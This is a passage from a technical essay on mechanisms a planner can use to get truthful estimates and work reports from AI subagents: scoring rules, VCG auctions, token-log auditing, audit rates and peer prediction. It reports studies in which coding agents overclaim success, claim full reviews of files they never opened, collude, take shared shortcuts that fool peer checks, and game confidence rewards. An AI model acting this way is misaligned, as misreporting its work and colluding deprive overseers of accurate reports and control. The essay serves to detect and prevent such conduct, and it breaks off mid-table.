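Giving the Brier score more weight would not have solved this. Suppose that being chosen is worth b points, that the planner multiplies the Brier score by a weight w, and that a subagent's belief is d below the figure it needs. Exaggerating gains b and loses w × d² on average, so it is worthwhile whenever

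d < √(b / w)

With b = 1 and w = 100, every subagent within 0.1 of the cutoff should exaggerate. Raising w to 10,000 narrows this band to 0.01, but no weight eliminates it, because a subagent gets the whole benefit on reaching the cutoff, while the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is close to zero. If several subagents in the band exaggerate, they also raise the cutoff, and others may have to exaggerate to keep places they deserved.

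Compensated scoring cancels the benefit of being selected. A subagent that gains 1 point from selection also loses 1 point, so the figure it reports affects only its Brier score, and it does best by reporting truthfully. Craig Boutilier proposed this in 2011 for experts whose forecasts influence a decision. If the planner controls the benefit, it can get the same effect more simply by not rewarding selection. Compensation is more useful when selection brings an advantage that the planner can't withhold, but the planner then has to know how much that advantage is worth.

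Zhou and colleagues propose the audited pivot mechanism, which adds a VCG payment to compensated scoring. Suppose three subagents compete for two places, with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 that their material is relevant. Each chosen subagent earns 1 point if its material proves relevant and pays a charge equal to what the others lose because it takes part. The subagent at 0.6 takes a place that would have gone to the one at 0.5, so it pays 0.5 and gains 0.1 on average. If the subagent at 0.5 reports 0.7, it displaces the one at 0.6 and pays 0.6, for an average loss of 0.1. The Brier score, with a weight of 1, deducts another 0.2² = 0.04. Under compensated scoring alone, the subagent would have lost only the 0.04.

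The proof combines two earlier ones. Under the VCG payments, no report gives a subagent a higher payoff than the truth, but without the Brier score the last subagent could report anything below 0.6 and get the same payoff. Adding the Brier score makes the truthful report the only best one, because only reporting the true belief maximises the expected score.

Zhou and colleagues tested both mechanisms with the same 200 queries and gave the agents a calculator that listed how many points each possible figure would earn on average. It didn't mark the best figure, so the agents chose for themselves. In the table, a matching selection is the same one that the agents' original, frozen figures would have produced.

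| Payment rule | Average distance from frozen figure | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff | Matching selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both mechanisms nearly ended the exaggeration, but the test was easy. The calculator already used each agent's frozen figure as that agent's belief, so the agent only had to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues did not test the mechanisms without the calculator, so it isn't known whether agents would respond to a description of the rules alone.

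The simpler rule also produced more matching selections. The pivot mechanism did better in simulations where a program chose the figures using slightly inaccurate calculations, because a lie that changes the selection costs more under that mechanism. At one level of error, 11.2% of decisions changed the selection under the pivot mechanism, compared with 18.6% under compensated scoring. Both rules become unreliable if the planner misjudges the benefit of being chosen. In a representative test with a 5% error, 46.5% of selections matched under the pivot mechanism and about 15% under compensated scoring.

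Truthful reports are also only as useful as the beliefs behind them. In another test, the agents first revised their beliefs together, which improved their Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198. But choosing by the revised beliefs made the search results worse, lowering a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.453 to 0.364. The agents' calibration had apparently improved at the expense of their discrimination, which a payment rule can't restore by making them report truthfully.

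Under both mechanisms, the planner needs to know whether each piece of work was good, including work it didn't choose. To save effort, it can audit a random share and scale up the rewards and penalties that depend on the result. If it audits a tenth, it multiplies them by ten, which leaves the average payment unchanged. But in the web-search task, the variance of the payments was 15.4 times as high at that rate as with full auditing, and in a task where agents diagnosed database faults, it was 30.1 times as high. With six agents, more than half of the rounds had no audit. The truthfulness proof assumes that agents care only about their average payment, but a cautious agent might prefer a report that makes its payment less variable.

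### Do language models bid truthfully?

A rule that makes truthful reporting the best strategy helps only if the subagent works this out or has learned to behave as if it had. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested language models in three-bidder auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid. Each model knew what the item was worth to it, between $0 and $49, and should have bid that amount.

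In another version of the auction, the price rose in steps, and each bidder chose at every step whether to stay in. The two formats lead to the same result if every bidder plays well. The table shows the average difference between bid and value for four older models.

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
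| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four bid too little in the sealed auction. They were buying, so this corresponds to a subagent overstating its cost when it sells its work. They seem to have applied a strategy from auctions where the winner pays its own bid and should bid below its value. GPT-4o wrote that it would bid below its value in 60% to 68% of its plans, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

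The rising price brought every model's bids closer to its true value, perhaps because each decision is simple. A planner buying work could instead use a falling price, asking subagents at each step whether they would still do the job, though every extra question uses tokens. In the sealed auction, explaining the possible outcomes also helped, cutting the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.29, but asking the models to think about their opponents' bids raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

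The newer models in the study (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were off by only $0.03 on average in the ordinary sealed auction. But when the instructions instead described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these cases it had correctly worked out the best bid for the wrong kind of auction. Gemini's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT models were unaffected.

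Models can also differ in honesty without changing who wins. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two Llama models. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every auction with both models, so a planner that checked only who won would have missed the difference.

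The same researchers asked three agents to agree among themselves on how to divide five tasks, and the agents succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. To succeed, all three had to accept the same assignment within six rounds. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict message format and the weak model contributed to the failures. In a VCG auction, the subagents don't have to agree on anything, because the planner collects their reports and does the calculation.

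The bidders in both sets of auctions read their true value in the prompt. A subagent bidding for the conversion script has to estimate its own cost and chance of success, so even an honest bid can be wrong. Before relying on VCG, a planner should at least test each model with the exact instructions it will use, on mock jobs where the prompt states the cost.

### A claimed proof that VCG fails for language models

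*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents a theorem that VCG can't make truthful reporting the best strategy for language models, because their preferences depend on their prompts. The theorem assumes, plausibly, that a model prefers outcome X to outcome Y with one prompt and Y to X with another. The thesis then argues that some combination of prompts always lets an agent gain by reporting the preference it would have had under a different prompt.

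For example, suppose that under its actual prompt, agent 1 values X at 10 points more than Y, and that the other agents together value X at 11 points more than Y. If agent 1 reports truthfully, the mechanism chooses X. If it instead reports the preference it would have under the other prompt, and that preference favors Y strongly enough, the mechanism chooses Y. Agent 1 then loses 10 points of its own value but, according to the thesis, pays 11 points less, for a net gain of 1 point.

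But VCG would charge agent 1 more for choosing Y. Its charge is the harm it does to the others:

charge = (value to the others without agent 1) − (value to the others with agent 1)

Switching to Y harms the others by 11 points, so the charge rises by 11, and agent 1 loses 21 points in total. The formula in Guo's proof has the two terms reversed, so it charges an agent more when the others do better. With the correct formula, the supposedly profitable lie leaves agent 1 worse off, and the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow.

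The conclusion also conflicts with the general proof given earlier, which uses only the agent's preference when it reports. The proof doesn't depend on what the same model would have preferred under another prompt, just as a second-price auction doesn't depend on whether bidders wanted the item last week.

Prompt-dependence can still cause other problems. If the planner adds new instructions after the bidding, the winner may no longer want the outcome it bid for. Whoever writes a subagent's prompt can also change what it wants, and VCG will then choose outcomes that suit the prompt writer. And as Claude Sonnet 5 showed, the wording can affect whether a model recognises that truth is its best report. For this last problem, Guo's thesis sensibly recommends mechanisms in which the honest choice is obviously safe at every step, such as the rising-price auction.

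### Collusion among copies

VCG makes lying unprofitable for a subagent that acts alone, but Archer notes that groups can sometimes gain by coordinating their lies. In the script example, B loses to A and receives nothing. If B reports a success probability of 0.2 instead of 0.6, its apparent net value falls from 40 to zero. A then receives 100 points on success and nothing on failure, in either case 40 more than if B had told the truth, and the planner keeps nothing. B receives nothing from the planner whether or not it lies, so it would profit from even a small share of A's gain.

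Two rival companies would need a way to divide the 40 points, but copies of one model trained on the team's total points would not, because B would benefit directly from A's payment. A planner that uses VCG should therefore make sure each subagent's reward depends only on its own payment. Even then, copies with the same prompt are likely to reason alike. If one overstates its costs because it decides that bidders normally do, the others probably will too, and the second-lowest report will be too high.

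Zhou and colleagues' guarantees do not cover collusion, but some agents do seem inclined to form alliances. Two of the three agents in Huang and colleagues' GPU queue did so.

The planner can limit the damage by entering a bid of its own, based on past jobs. Suppose it estimates from those jobs that a standard model would write the script with an expected net value of 35 points. A can then receive no more than 65 points on success and −35 on failure, however low B's report is, and the planner keeps at least 35. The planner must not base its estimate on A's or B's reports, or the two subagents could lower it together.

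A subagent that can start others might also pretend to be several bidders. For example, the script and the crash fix are worth 100 points only as a pair, so one subagent that could do both would receive 100 points, because the planner would have nothing without it. If it entered as two subagents with one task each, they would receive 90 each, or 180 points in total. The planner should therefore treat all the subagents that one subagent has started as a single bidder.

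### What a payment to a subagent can be

An outside supplier can receive money. A subagent within a company could receive tokens for later jobs, or a developer could use the points as rewards in training. VCG assumes that a subagent values every point equally and that the planner can take points away as well as give them.

A subagent that starts with nothing has no points to cover a fine, so the planner has to give every bidder the same starting balance, whether it wins or not. Adding 40 points to both of the winner's payments instead would keep A from ever owing anything, but B's false claim would then gain it 20 points on average instead of losing 20. In the script example, a starting balance of 100 points each would always be enough, because the fine equals the best rival's net value, which can't exceed the value of the job.

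If the points are training rewards, the planner can run a deficit, since it can create as many points as it likes. But VCG then no longer insures the planner against failure, as it would a buyer who pays money, because the 40 points that A forfeits after a failure don't help the company move its billing records.

If subagents are paid in tokens for later jobs, the deficit must again be covered with actual tokens, and a subagent may not value a second 100,000 tokens as much as the first. Such payments would also make an honest subagent's future budget depend on luck, and might leave the best subagent short of tokens just after a failure. A fresh copy with no later jobs can't use the tokens, so the payment is only a number in its prompt. That number may still affect its report if it has learned to pursue high scores.

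For ordinary jobs inside one company, the planner may not need an auction. If it has a good record of how often A and B succeed and how many tokens they use, it can compare their net values without asking them. VCG is more useful when the planner is choosing between outside suppliers, or when the subagents know something about the job that the planner can't learn from the record.

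## Checking what was spent and done against the record

Scoring rules and VCG payments both depend on the planner learning, after the job, how many tokens the subagent used and whether its work succeeded. The planner can usually read the token count from a log. But it often has only the subagent's report on whether the work succeeded, and has to check that report against the transcript, the files and the test results.

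### Reading the token log

Agent software counts tokens as a job runs. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, keeps a running total of each model's cost and the tokens it reads and writes. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also records how long the model calls took. Anthropic's *SDK Cost Tracking* tells developers to count text written to the cache separately from text read back from it, because the two have different prices.

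The planner should read these logs instead of asking the subagent. A subagent can't measure its own usage, so it would have to guess or look up the same logs, and either would use more tokens. The subagent's incentives also don't affect what the logs record.

The log needs careful reading when subagents start their own subagents. Anthropic's *cost tracking* guide distinguishes a field that excludes the subagents' tokens from one that covers the whole tree. Suppose C uses 150,000 tokens itself and starts two helpers that use 100,000 each. The narrower field shows 150,000 tokens and the wider one shows 350,000. If a planner read only the narrower field, C would appear to have needed less than half of its grant, and the planner might cut the next one.

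Resuming a job can cause a planner to overcount. As Anthropic notes, the total for a resumed session includes what the session had already spent, so a planner that adds the totals from both runs counts the first run's spending twice.

### When the provider controls the count

A company that rents a model has to rely on the provider's count, and it often can't see what the provider counted. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Most major providers charge for both the reasoning and the answer but return only the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens.

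Even someone who can see the output can't be sure how many tokens the model generated, because a model can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might produce the word as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while a dishonest provider reports and charges for four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus".

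A provider could make it harder to hide overcharging through split words by publishing the probability of each token. Many services let a model choose only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities add up to some share p, so an unusual split would stand out. But Artola Velasco and colleagues found a method that takes little compute and splits tokens in plausible ways. With a small Llama model set to give varied answers, a provider could overcharge by 11.2% when p was 0.99, but by only 0.28% when p was 0.90. They prove that when the total price is the sum of the prices of individual tokens, it removes the incentive to split words only if it depends on the characters in the tokens, so that splitting a word earns nothing extra. Even then, the customer can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, and a longer answer earns the provider more.

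*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) introduces a test in which a trusted outside auditor sends a provider queries one at a time and accumulates evidence. The test always detects misreporting eventually, and has only a small chance of accusing an honest provider.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to audit hidden reasoning. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints into one short code, which it gives to an auditor. Changing any fingerprint later would change the code. The auditor requests a random sample of the fingerprints and checks that they match the code. Because a provider could still pad the reasoning with filler, the auditor also scores how well the sampled pieces fit the surrounding text and the answer.

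This audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. It also requires the provider's cooperation. *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that existing audits of token counts, including this one, can discourage overcharging but can't guarantee an accurate bill.

A correct count can also include tokens that nobody needed. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) considers providers that secretly make a model write longer answers, which may still be correct and look ordinary. It proposes testing for this by pushing the service towards even longer output. This lengthens an ordinary service's answers a lot, but has much less effect if the service has already inflated them.

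Brokers that pass an agent's calls on to providers can also misreport what was spent. Suppose agent C makes a $1 call and a $3 call, and the broker lists the $3 receipt twice and omits the other. Both entries come from a genuine receipt and add up to the reported total of $6, so a planner that checks each receipt separately finds nothing wrong. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that exposes the duplicate by having both sides sign each handover and then matching accepted calls to receipts one to one. The system rejected all 1,600 attacks in one set of tests and added about 60 milliseconds of processing per request.

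A planner that buys from an outside supplier without such a system can agree on a price for the finished job. The payment then doesn't depend on the token count, but the planner still has to check whether the supplier finished the job.

### How often work reports go beyond the record

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked reports from real programming sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents on public projects. The paper calls a claim about an agent's own work unfaithful if the claim is false or goes beyond what the records support.

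The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each and kept 435. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it clearly went further than the evidence, so a missing test alone was not enough.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of those 162, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share may be higher, because a report with only unresolved claims did not count as unfaithful. The developers chose to publish their logs, so their sessions may not be typical.

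The researchers classified 339 claims to see what goes wrong. The claims came from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | All changes were in place, though part of the page still had the old text boxes |
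| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | There were 14 pending to-do items, though the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One component caused the missing sound, though no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new fix was live and healthy, though the old version was still running |

These shares describe problems that users noticed. A wrong explanation is probably harder to notice than a missing feature, so the table may understate how common wrong explanations are.

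In one of these cases, an agent had to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes for a project's maintainers to review. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main copy of the project, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded the work again under the name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. Eventually it found the right copy and uploaded the work there, and a final check showed the pull request pointing to the new version with no conflicts.

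Every step in the original report was real, and a planner that checked for passing tests would have found 225. Only the pull request could show whether the job was done. Before accepting a report, a planner should therefore work out which record would look different if the claim were false, and read that record.

Subagents can make their reports easier to check. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unchecked. For the conversion script, A might report that version 7 converted 10,000 sample records without an error and that it had not tried the full database. The planner could check the sample result in the log and would know that the full database had not been tried.

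### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier records. Its instructions draw on the four categories. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

FaithDetector caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims (its recall), compared with 59.71% for the baseline, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct (its precision), compared with 78.75%. For every 100 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector therefore caught about 87 and raised about 9 false alarms, while the baseline caught about 60 and raised about 16.

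In one false alarm, the agent had run a standard installation command that normally creates a certain file, then reported that the file existed without checking. The researchers accepted the claim because the command had succeeded. The same researchers labelled the claims and designed the detector, so the labels and the detector may share some mistakes.

Precision also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. Judging from the published figures, about a fifth of the tested claims were unfaithful. If only one in 50 were, the same error rates would produce about 17 correct alarms and 22 false ones per 1,000 claims. A planner with subagents that reliable would get more false alarms than correct ones, so it should treat an alarm as a reason to check the record.

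### Claims of success and admissions of failure

A planner that can't check everything should start with claims of success. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build new agents, extend existing ones or improve their scores. For two of these tasks, it compared the final reports with the records, which contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones.

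All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion. None of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure were contradicted, although with so few reports the true rate could still be as high as 13%. If a subagent reports that it failed, the planner can usually believe it and focus its checks on other reports.

In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the coding agent had vouched for code without ever running the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program worked on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A planner can catch this without understanding the code by computing a hash (a short string that changes if the file changes) for the tested and delivered versions and comparing the two.

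Coding agents delivered an extended agent in 33 cases, and in 13 of these the extended agent also overclaimed when it ran, reporting results that its own logs or files contradicted. A planner several layers up could therefore receive a false claim that originated with an agent it had no information about.

The planner should also ask directly about shortcuts. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that agents disclosed all 55 of their shortcuts on impossible tasks when asked for a final report, whereas Claude Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of 52 shortcuts before being asked.

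### Testing whether a subagent did the reading

C's security search is harder to check than a finished script, but if C claims to have reviewed every file, the planner can compare that claim with C's tool calls.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checked the work of twelve models against the record in five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service. Each job had between 100 and 519 files, which together fit within the context window of every commercial model tested. For each file, the researchers listed the lines that appeared in no other file. They counted the file as opened if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. A file name in a command did not count, because a command can list or copy a file without showing its contents to the agent.

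Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The researchers had also planted flaws in the files, which makes it possible to measure how much the missing work mattered.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted flaws missed |
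|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6 Terra reported after a software review that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A planner that checked only whether each statement was true would have accepted that report. It is safer for the planner to list the unopened files itself and attach the list to the report.

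These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered flaws, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Ordinary reviews may therefore go better.

In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited splitting the reading among subagents. Requiring it raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often when splitting was required, 93.8% of the time instead of 80.7%. But because there were far fewer incomplete reviews, the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. To check reports against the record, a planner has to collect the transcripts of every subagent, including those that other subagents started.

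### Why reading a file doesn't prove care

The tool log can show that a subagent didn't do the reading, but not that it attended to what it read. Among runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Agents reported a planted flaw 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool output, compared with 1.8% when some or all of the evidence was missing.

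Smyth and colleagues also gave a model single proofs that contained an error. In some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without saying so, then approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The log for such a run would look exactly like the log of a careful review. Its token count would not show whether the review was careful either, since agents often use many tokens just reopening the same files.

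A planner can test C's care by planting flaws in a copy of the code. Suppose it plants five and C reports four. This is encouraging, but a subagent that finds each flaw only half the time would still find at least four in 19% of such tests. The planner therefore needs results from many jobs to estimate C's skill. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, and the planner has to keep them out of the finished product.

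### False reports and dishonest ones

These checks don't show why a subagent made a false claim, and they don't always show that the claim was false. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent filtered a code checker's output, kept only a line recording that 236 files had been examined and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run but not that the files had passed, so the report was unsupported when the agent wrote it. A later check found a formatting error. Neither the lack of support nor the later error shows whether the agent misunderstood the line or knew that it was insufficient evidence.

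Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. Their prompts offered no reward for claiming a full review and put no pressure on the agents, so the false claims were probably not a calculated response to the prompt. They could come from a habit learned in training, or an agent might lose track of what it had opened during a long run.

If a subagent had already seen facts that contradict its report, the planner has better evidence of something worse than ignorance. In work by Wang and colleagues, the model Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete and reported that all the agent's citations worked. One round earlier, it had received feedback that neither practice case had any matching citations. It may have ignored the feedback or failed to connect it with the claim.

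All nine of the contradicted reports erred towards success, which suggests a habit or a motive more than confusion. As with estimates, the planner can tell habit from motive by running the same review with and without a bonus for full coverage.

The planner can reject a false report without knowing what caused it. It needs to know the cause only when deciding whether penalties would help.

### How often to audit

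Suppose C does respond to rewards. Let g be what C gains from a false report if nobody catches it, and L what it loses if an audit does, both compared with doing the job and reporting honestly. If the planner audits a random share q of reports, C's average gain from the false report is

(1 − q) × g − q × L

This is negative, so that honesty pays better, when

q > g / (g + L)

For example, suppose the planner pays C 100 points for a full security search. A full search costs C 60 points in tokens, and a quick look costs 20. An honest C earns 40 points. If C takes a quick look, claims a full search and escapes an audit, it earns 80, which is 40 more than honesty, so g is 40. If an audit catches it, C receives nothing, pays a fine of 40 and has still spent 20, so it ends at −60. That is 100 points worse than honesty, so L is 100. The planner therefore has to audit more than 40/140 of the reports,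 or about 29%.

| Fine | Loss if caught (L) | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | over 40% |
| 40 | 100 | over 29% |
| 240 | 300 | over 12% |

Larger fines reduce the need for audits, but they also make each false alarm more harmful to an honest subagent. They may lead C to write vaguely, because a claim to have "considered the main risks" can hardly fail an audit. The planner should therefore demand statements it can check, such as a list of the files C read in full. As with audits in payment rules, a low audit rate makes C's reward depend more on luck.

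The formula assumes that an audit always catches a false report. If an audit catches only 87% of them, the planner has to divide the required audit rate by 0.87, which raises it from 29% to 33%. If it catches only 25%, even auditing every report isn't enough with a fine of 40, and the planner has to improve the audit or raise the fine. The planner should choose which reports to audit after they arrive, so that C can't limit its careful work to the ones that will be audited.

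If C's false reports are honest mistakes, the planner should instead compare the tokens an audit uses with the tokens it saves. Suppose an audit uses 20,000 tokens and catches 87% of false reports, and that accepting a false one leads to 200,000 tokens of extra work. Auditing every report then saves tokens if more than 11.5% of them are false, because 0.115 × 0.87 × 200,000 is about 20,000. The planner can estimate the share of false reports by first auditing a small random sample.

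### Comparing subagents when there is no answer key

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the billing code to audit a report against, but the planner can give the same search to two subagents and compare their answers. Economists call this peer prediction when the agents' rewards depend on the comparison. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to get honest reports when the truth is unavailable or too expensive to find.

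Rewarding plain agreement would fail, because C and D could both answer "safe" every time. A better rule gives a point when they agree about the same file and subtracts one when C's answer about one file matches D's answer about a different file. The subtraction removes the reward for agreement that comes from luck or from always giving the same answer.

Suppose half the files contain a flaw, and a subagent that examines a file judges it correctly 80% of the time. If C and D err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

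| What C and D do | Agreement on the same file | Agreement on different files | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both examine the files | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| C examines them, D always answers "safe" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both call the longer half of the files flawed | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If D does the work, C gains by doing it too. But if both judge files by length, they earn almost three times as much as they would by examining the code, and the planner learns nothing about the code's flaws. Han and colleagues use a model in which each agent studies the task independently, but copies of one AI model may take the same shortcut without communicating.

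The rule would also give the same score if C and D both swapped their answers, calling every flawed file safe and every safe file flawed. Han and colleagues note that no peer-prediction rule can exclude this without some prior knowledge. Subagents are unlikely to swap labels by accident, and a few planted flaws would expose a swap.

Shared errors are the more serious problem. If C and D each miss 20% of flaws independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 20% get past both, and the second search adds false confidence without finding anything new. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence, as the optimistic bias shared by the judges in Kaddour and colleagues' tests showed.

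Disagreement is more useful to the planner than agreement. If C reports that a file is safe and D reports a flaw on line 40, at least one of them is wrong, and the planner can check that line. The planner can make such disagreements more likely by using different models, having C start from the login page and D from the database, and withholding each subagent's report from the other until both have answered.

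## Training subagents to report accurately

Audits and payments don't change the subagent, but a developer who can alter the model can also train it to report accurately. Training is especially well suited to correcting habitual errors, and every finished job provides training material.

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly. Both methods require the developer to know what an accurate report would have been. The developer can check a token estimate against a log and a work report against the record of what the subagent did, but needs many attempts to determine the right level of confidence.

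### Token estimates

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate how many more tokens it would need to solve a box-pushing puzzle. They made 794 training examples from recorded runs, each pairing a run up to some turn with the correct answer. The answer was "impossible" if the run failed or exceeded its budget. Otherwise, it was a range around the number of tokens the run used after that turn.

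These examples raised the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no judgements about whether it could finish within budget from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed the right format. The low starting score supports their conclusion. Half of the test cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%. The model probably scored lower because many of its answers were unusable, so the rise to 90% overstates how much it learned about the puzzles.

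Ranges were harder to learn. Before training, 10.5% of the model's ranges contained the true figure. Afterwards, that share depended on how wide the ranges in the training examples were.

| Ranges in the examples | Model's ranges that contained the true figure | Median error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% either side of the truth | 26% | 45% |
| 100 tokens either side | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens either side | over 90% | 170% |

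The puzzle's whole budget was 2,500 tokens, so a range up to 2,000 tokens wide nearly always contains the true figure but is almost useless to a planner.

Lin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to favour narrow ranges. A range earned 1.8 times the score used in their earlier tests, or nothing if it missed the true figure. Correctly answering "impossible" earned 0.2. After training, 47% of the ranges contained the true figure, and the median midpoint error was 28%.

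They attribute the remaining misses to the model's limited reasoning, but the reward may be part of the cause. Suppose a subagent believes it will need between 50,000 and 150,000 more tokens, with every figure equally likely. The range with the highest average reward is about 96,000 to 150,000, which misses 46% of the time. The full range would always contain the true figure, but its average reward would be less than a third as large. A developer who wants ranges that contain the true figure 90% of the time should instead ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles and score each with the percentile penalty described earlier.

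Reinforcement learning failed when Lin and colleagues skipped the supervised examples. The model either answered "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format. The first result makes sense given the rewards. When half of the cases are impossible, always answering "impossible" earns 0.1 on average. The untrained model's ranges were right about a tenth of the time, so always giving a range would have earned only about 0.05, even with ranges half as wide as the true figure. After training on the supervised examples, the model earns more by giving a range than by always answering "impossible".

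Results also varied greatly between tasks. After training on the simulated warehouse business, 78.5% of the model's cost ranges contained the true figure, and 56.7% of its token ranges did on the search task. But on SWE-bench, the task of the four most like ordinary delegated work, only 52.8% of the trained model's answers had the right format, and the model produced no ranges that the researchers could score.

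When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different task, the models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the task they were trained on. They mostly kept the answer format, but at most 10.5% of their ranges contained the true figure. A developer would therefore have to retrain such a model for each kind of job. A forecasting program such as TokenCast can learn from the same logs more easily, so training a subagent to estimate tokens doesn't seem worthwhile unless larger models transfer the skill better.

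### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning commonly gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and overstating confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward. If q is the stated confidence and o is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the model earns

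reward = o − (q − o)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true confidence. It also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, because its expected reward, p², rises with p, the probability that the answer is right.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this second property. If it replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to zero earns about 0. The model would therefore score higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

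Tan, Lin and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They prove that the Brier penalty has the same fault if its weight is greater than 1. At a weight of 2, for example, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%. In their experiments, models trained with faulty rewards sometimes gave wrong answers selectively, while models trained with sound rewards did not.

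Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. Before training, they removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. The table's last column gives the calibration error on six other question sets, including mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error elsewhere |
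|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
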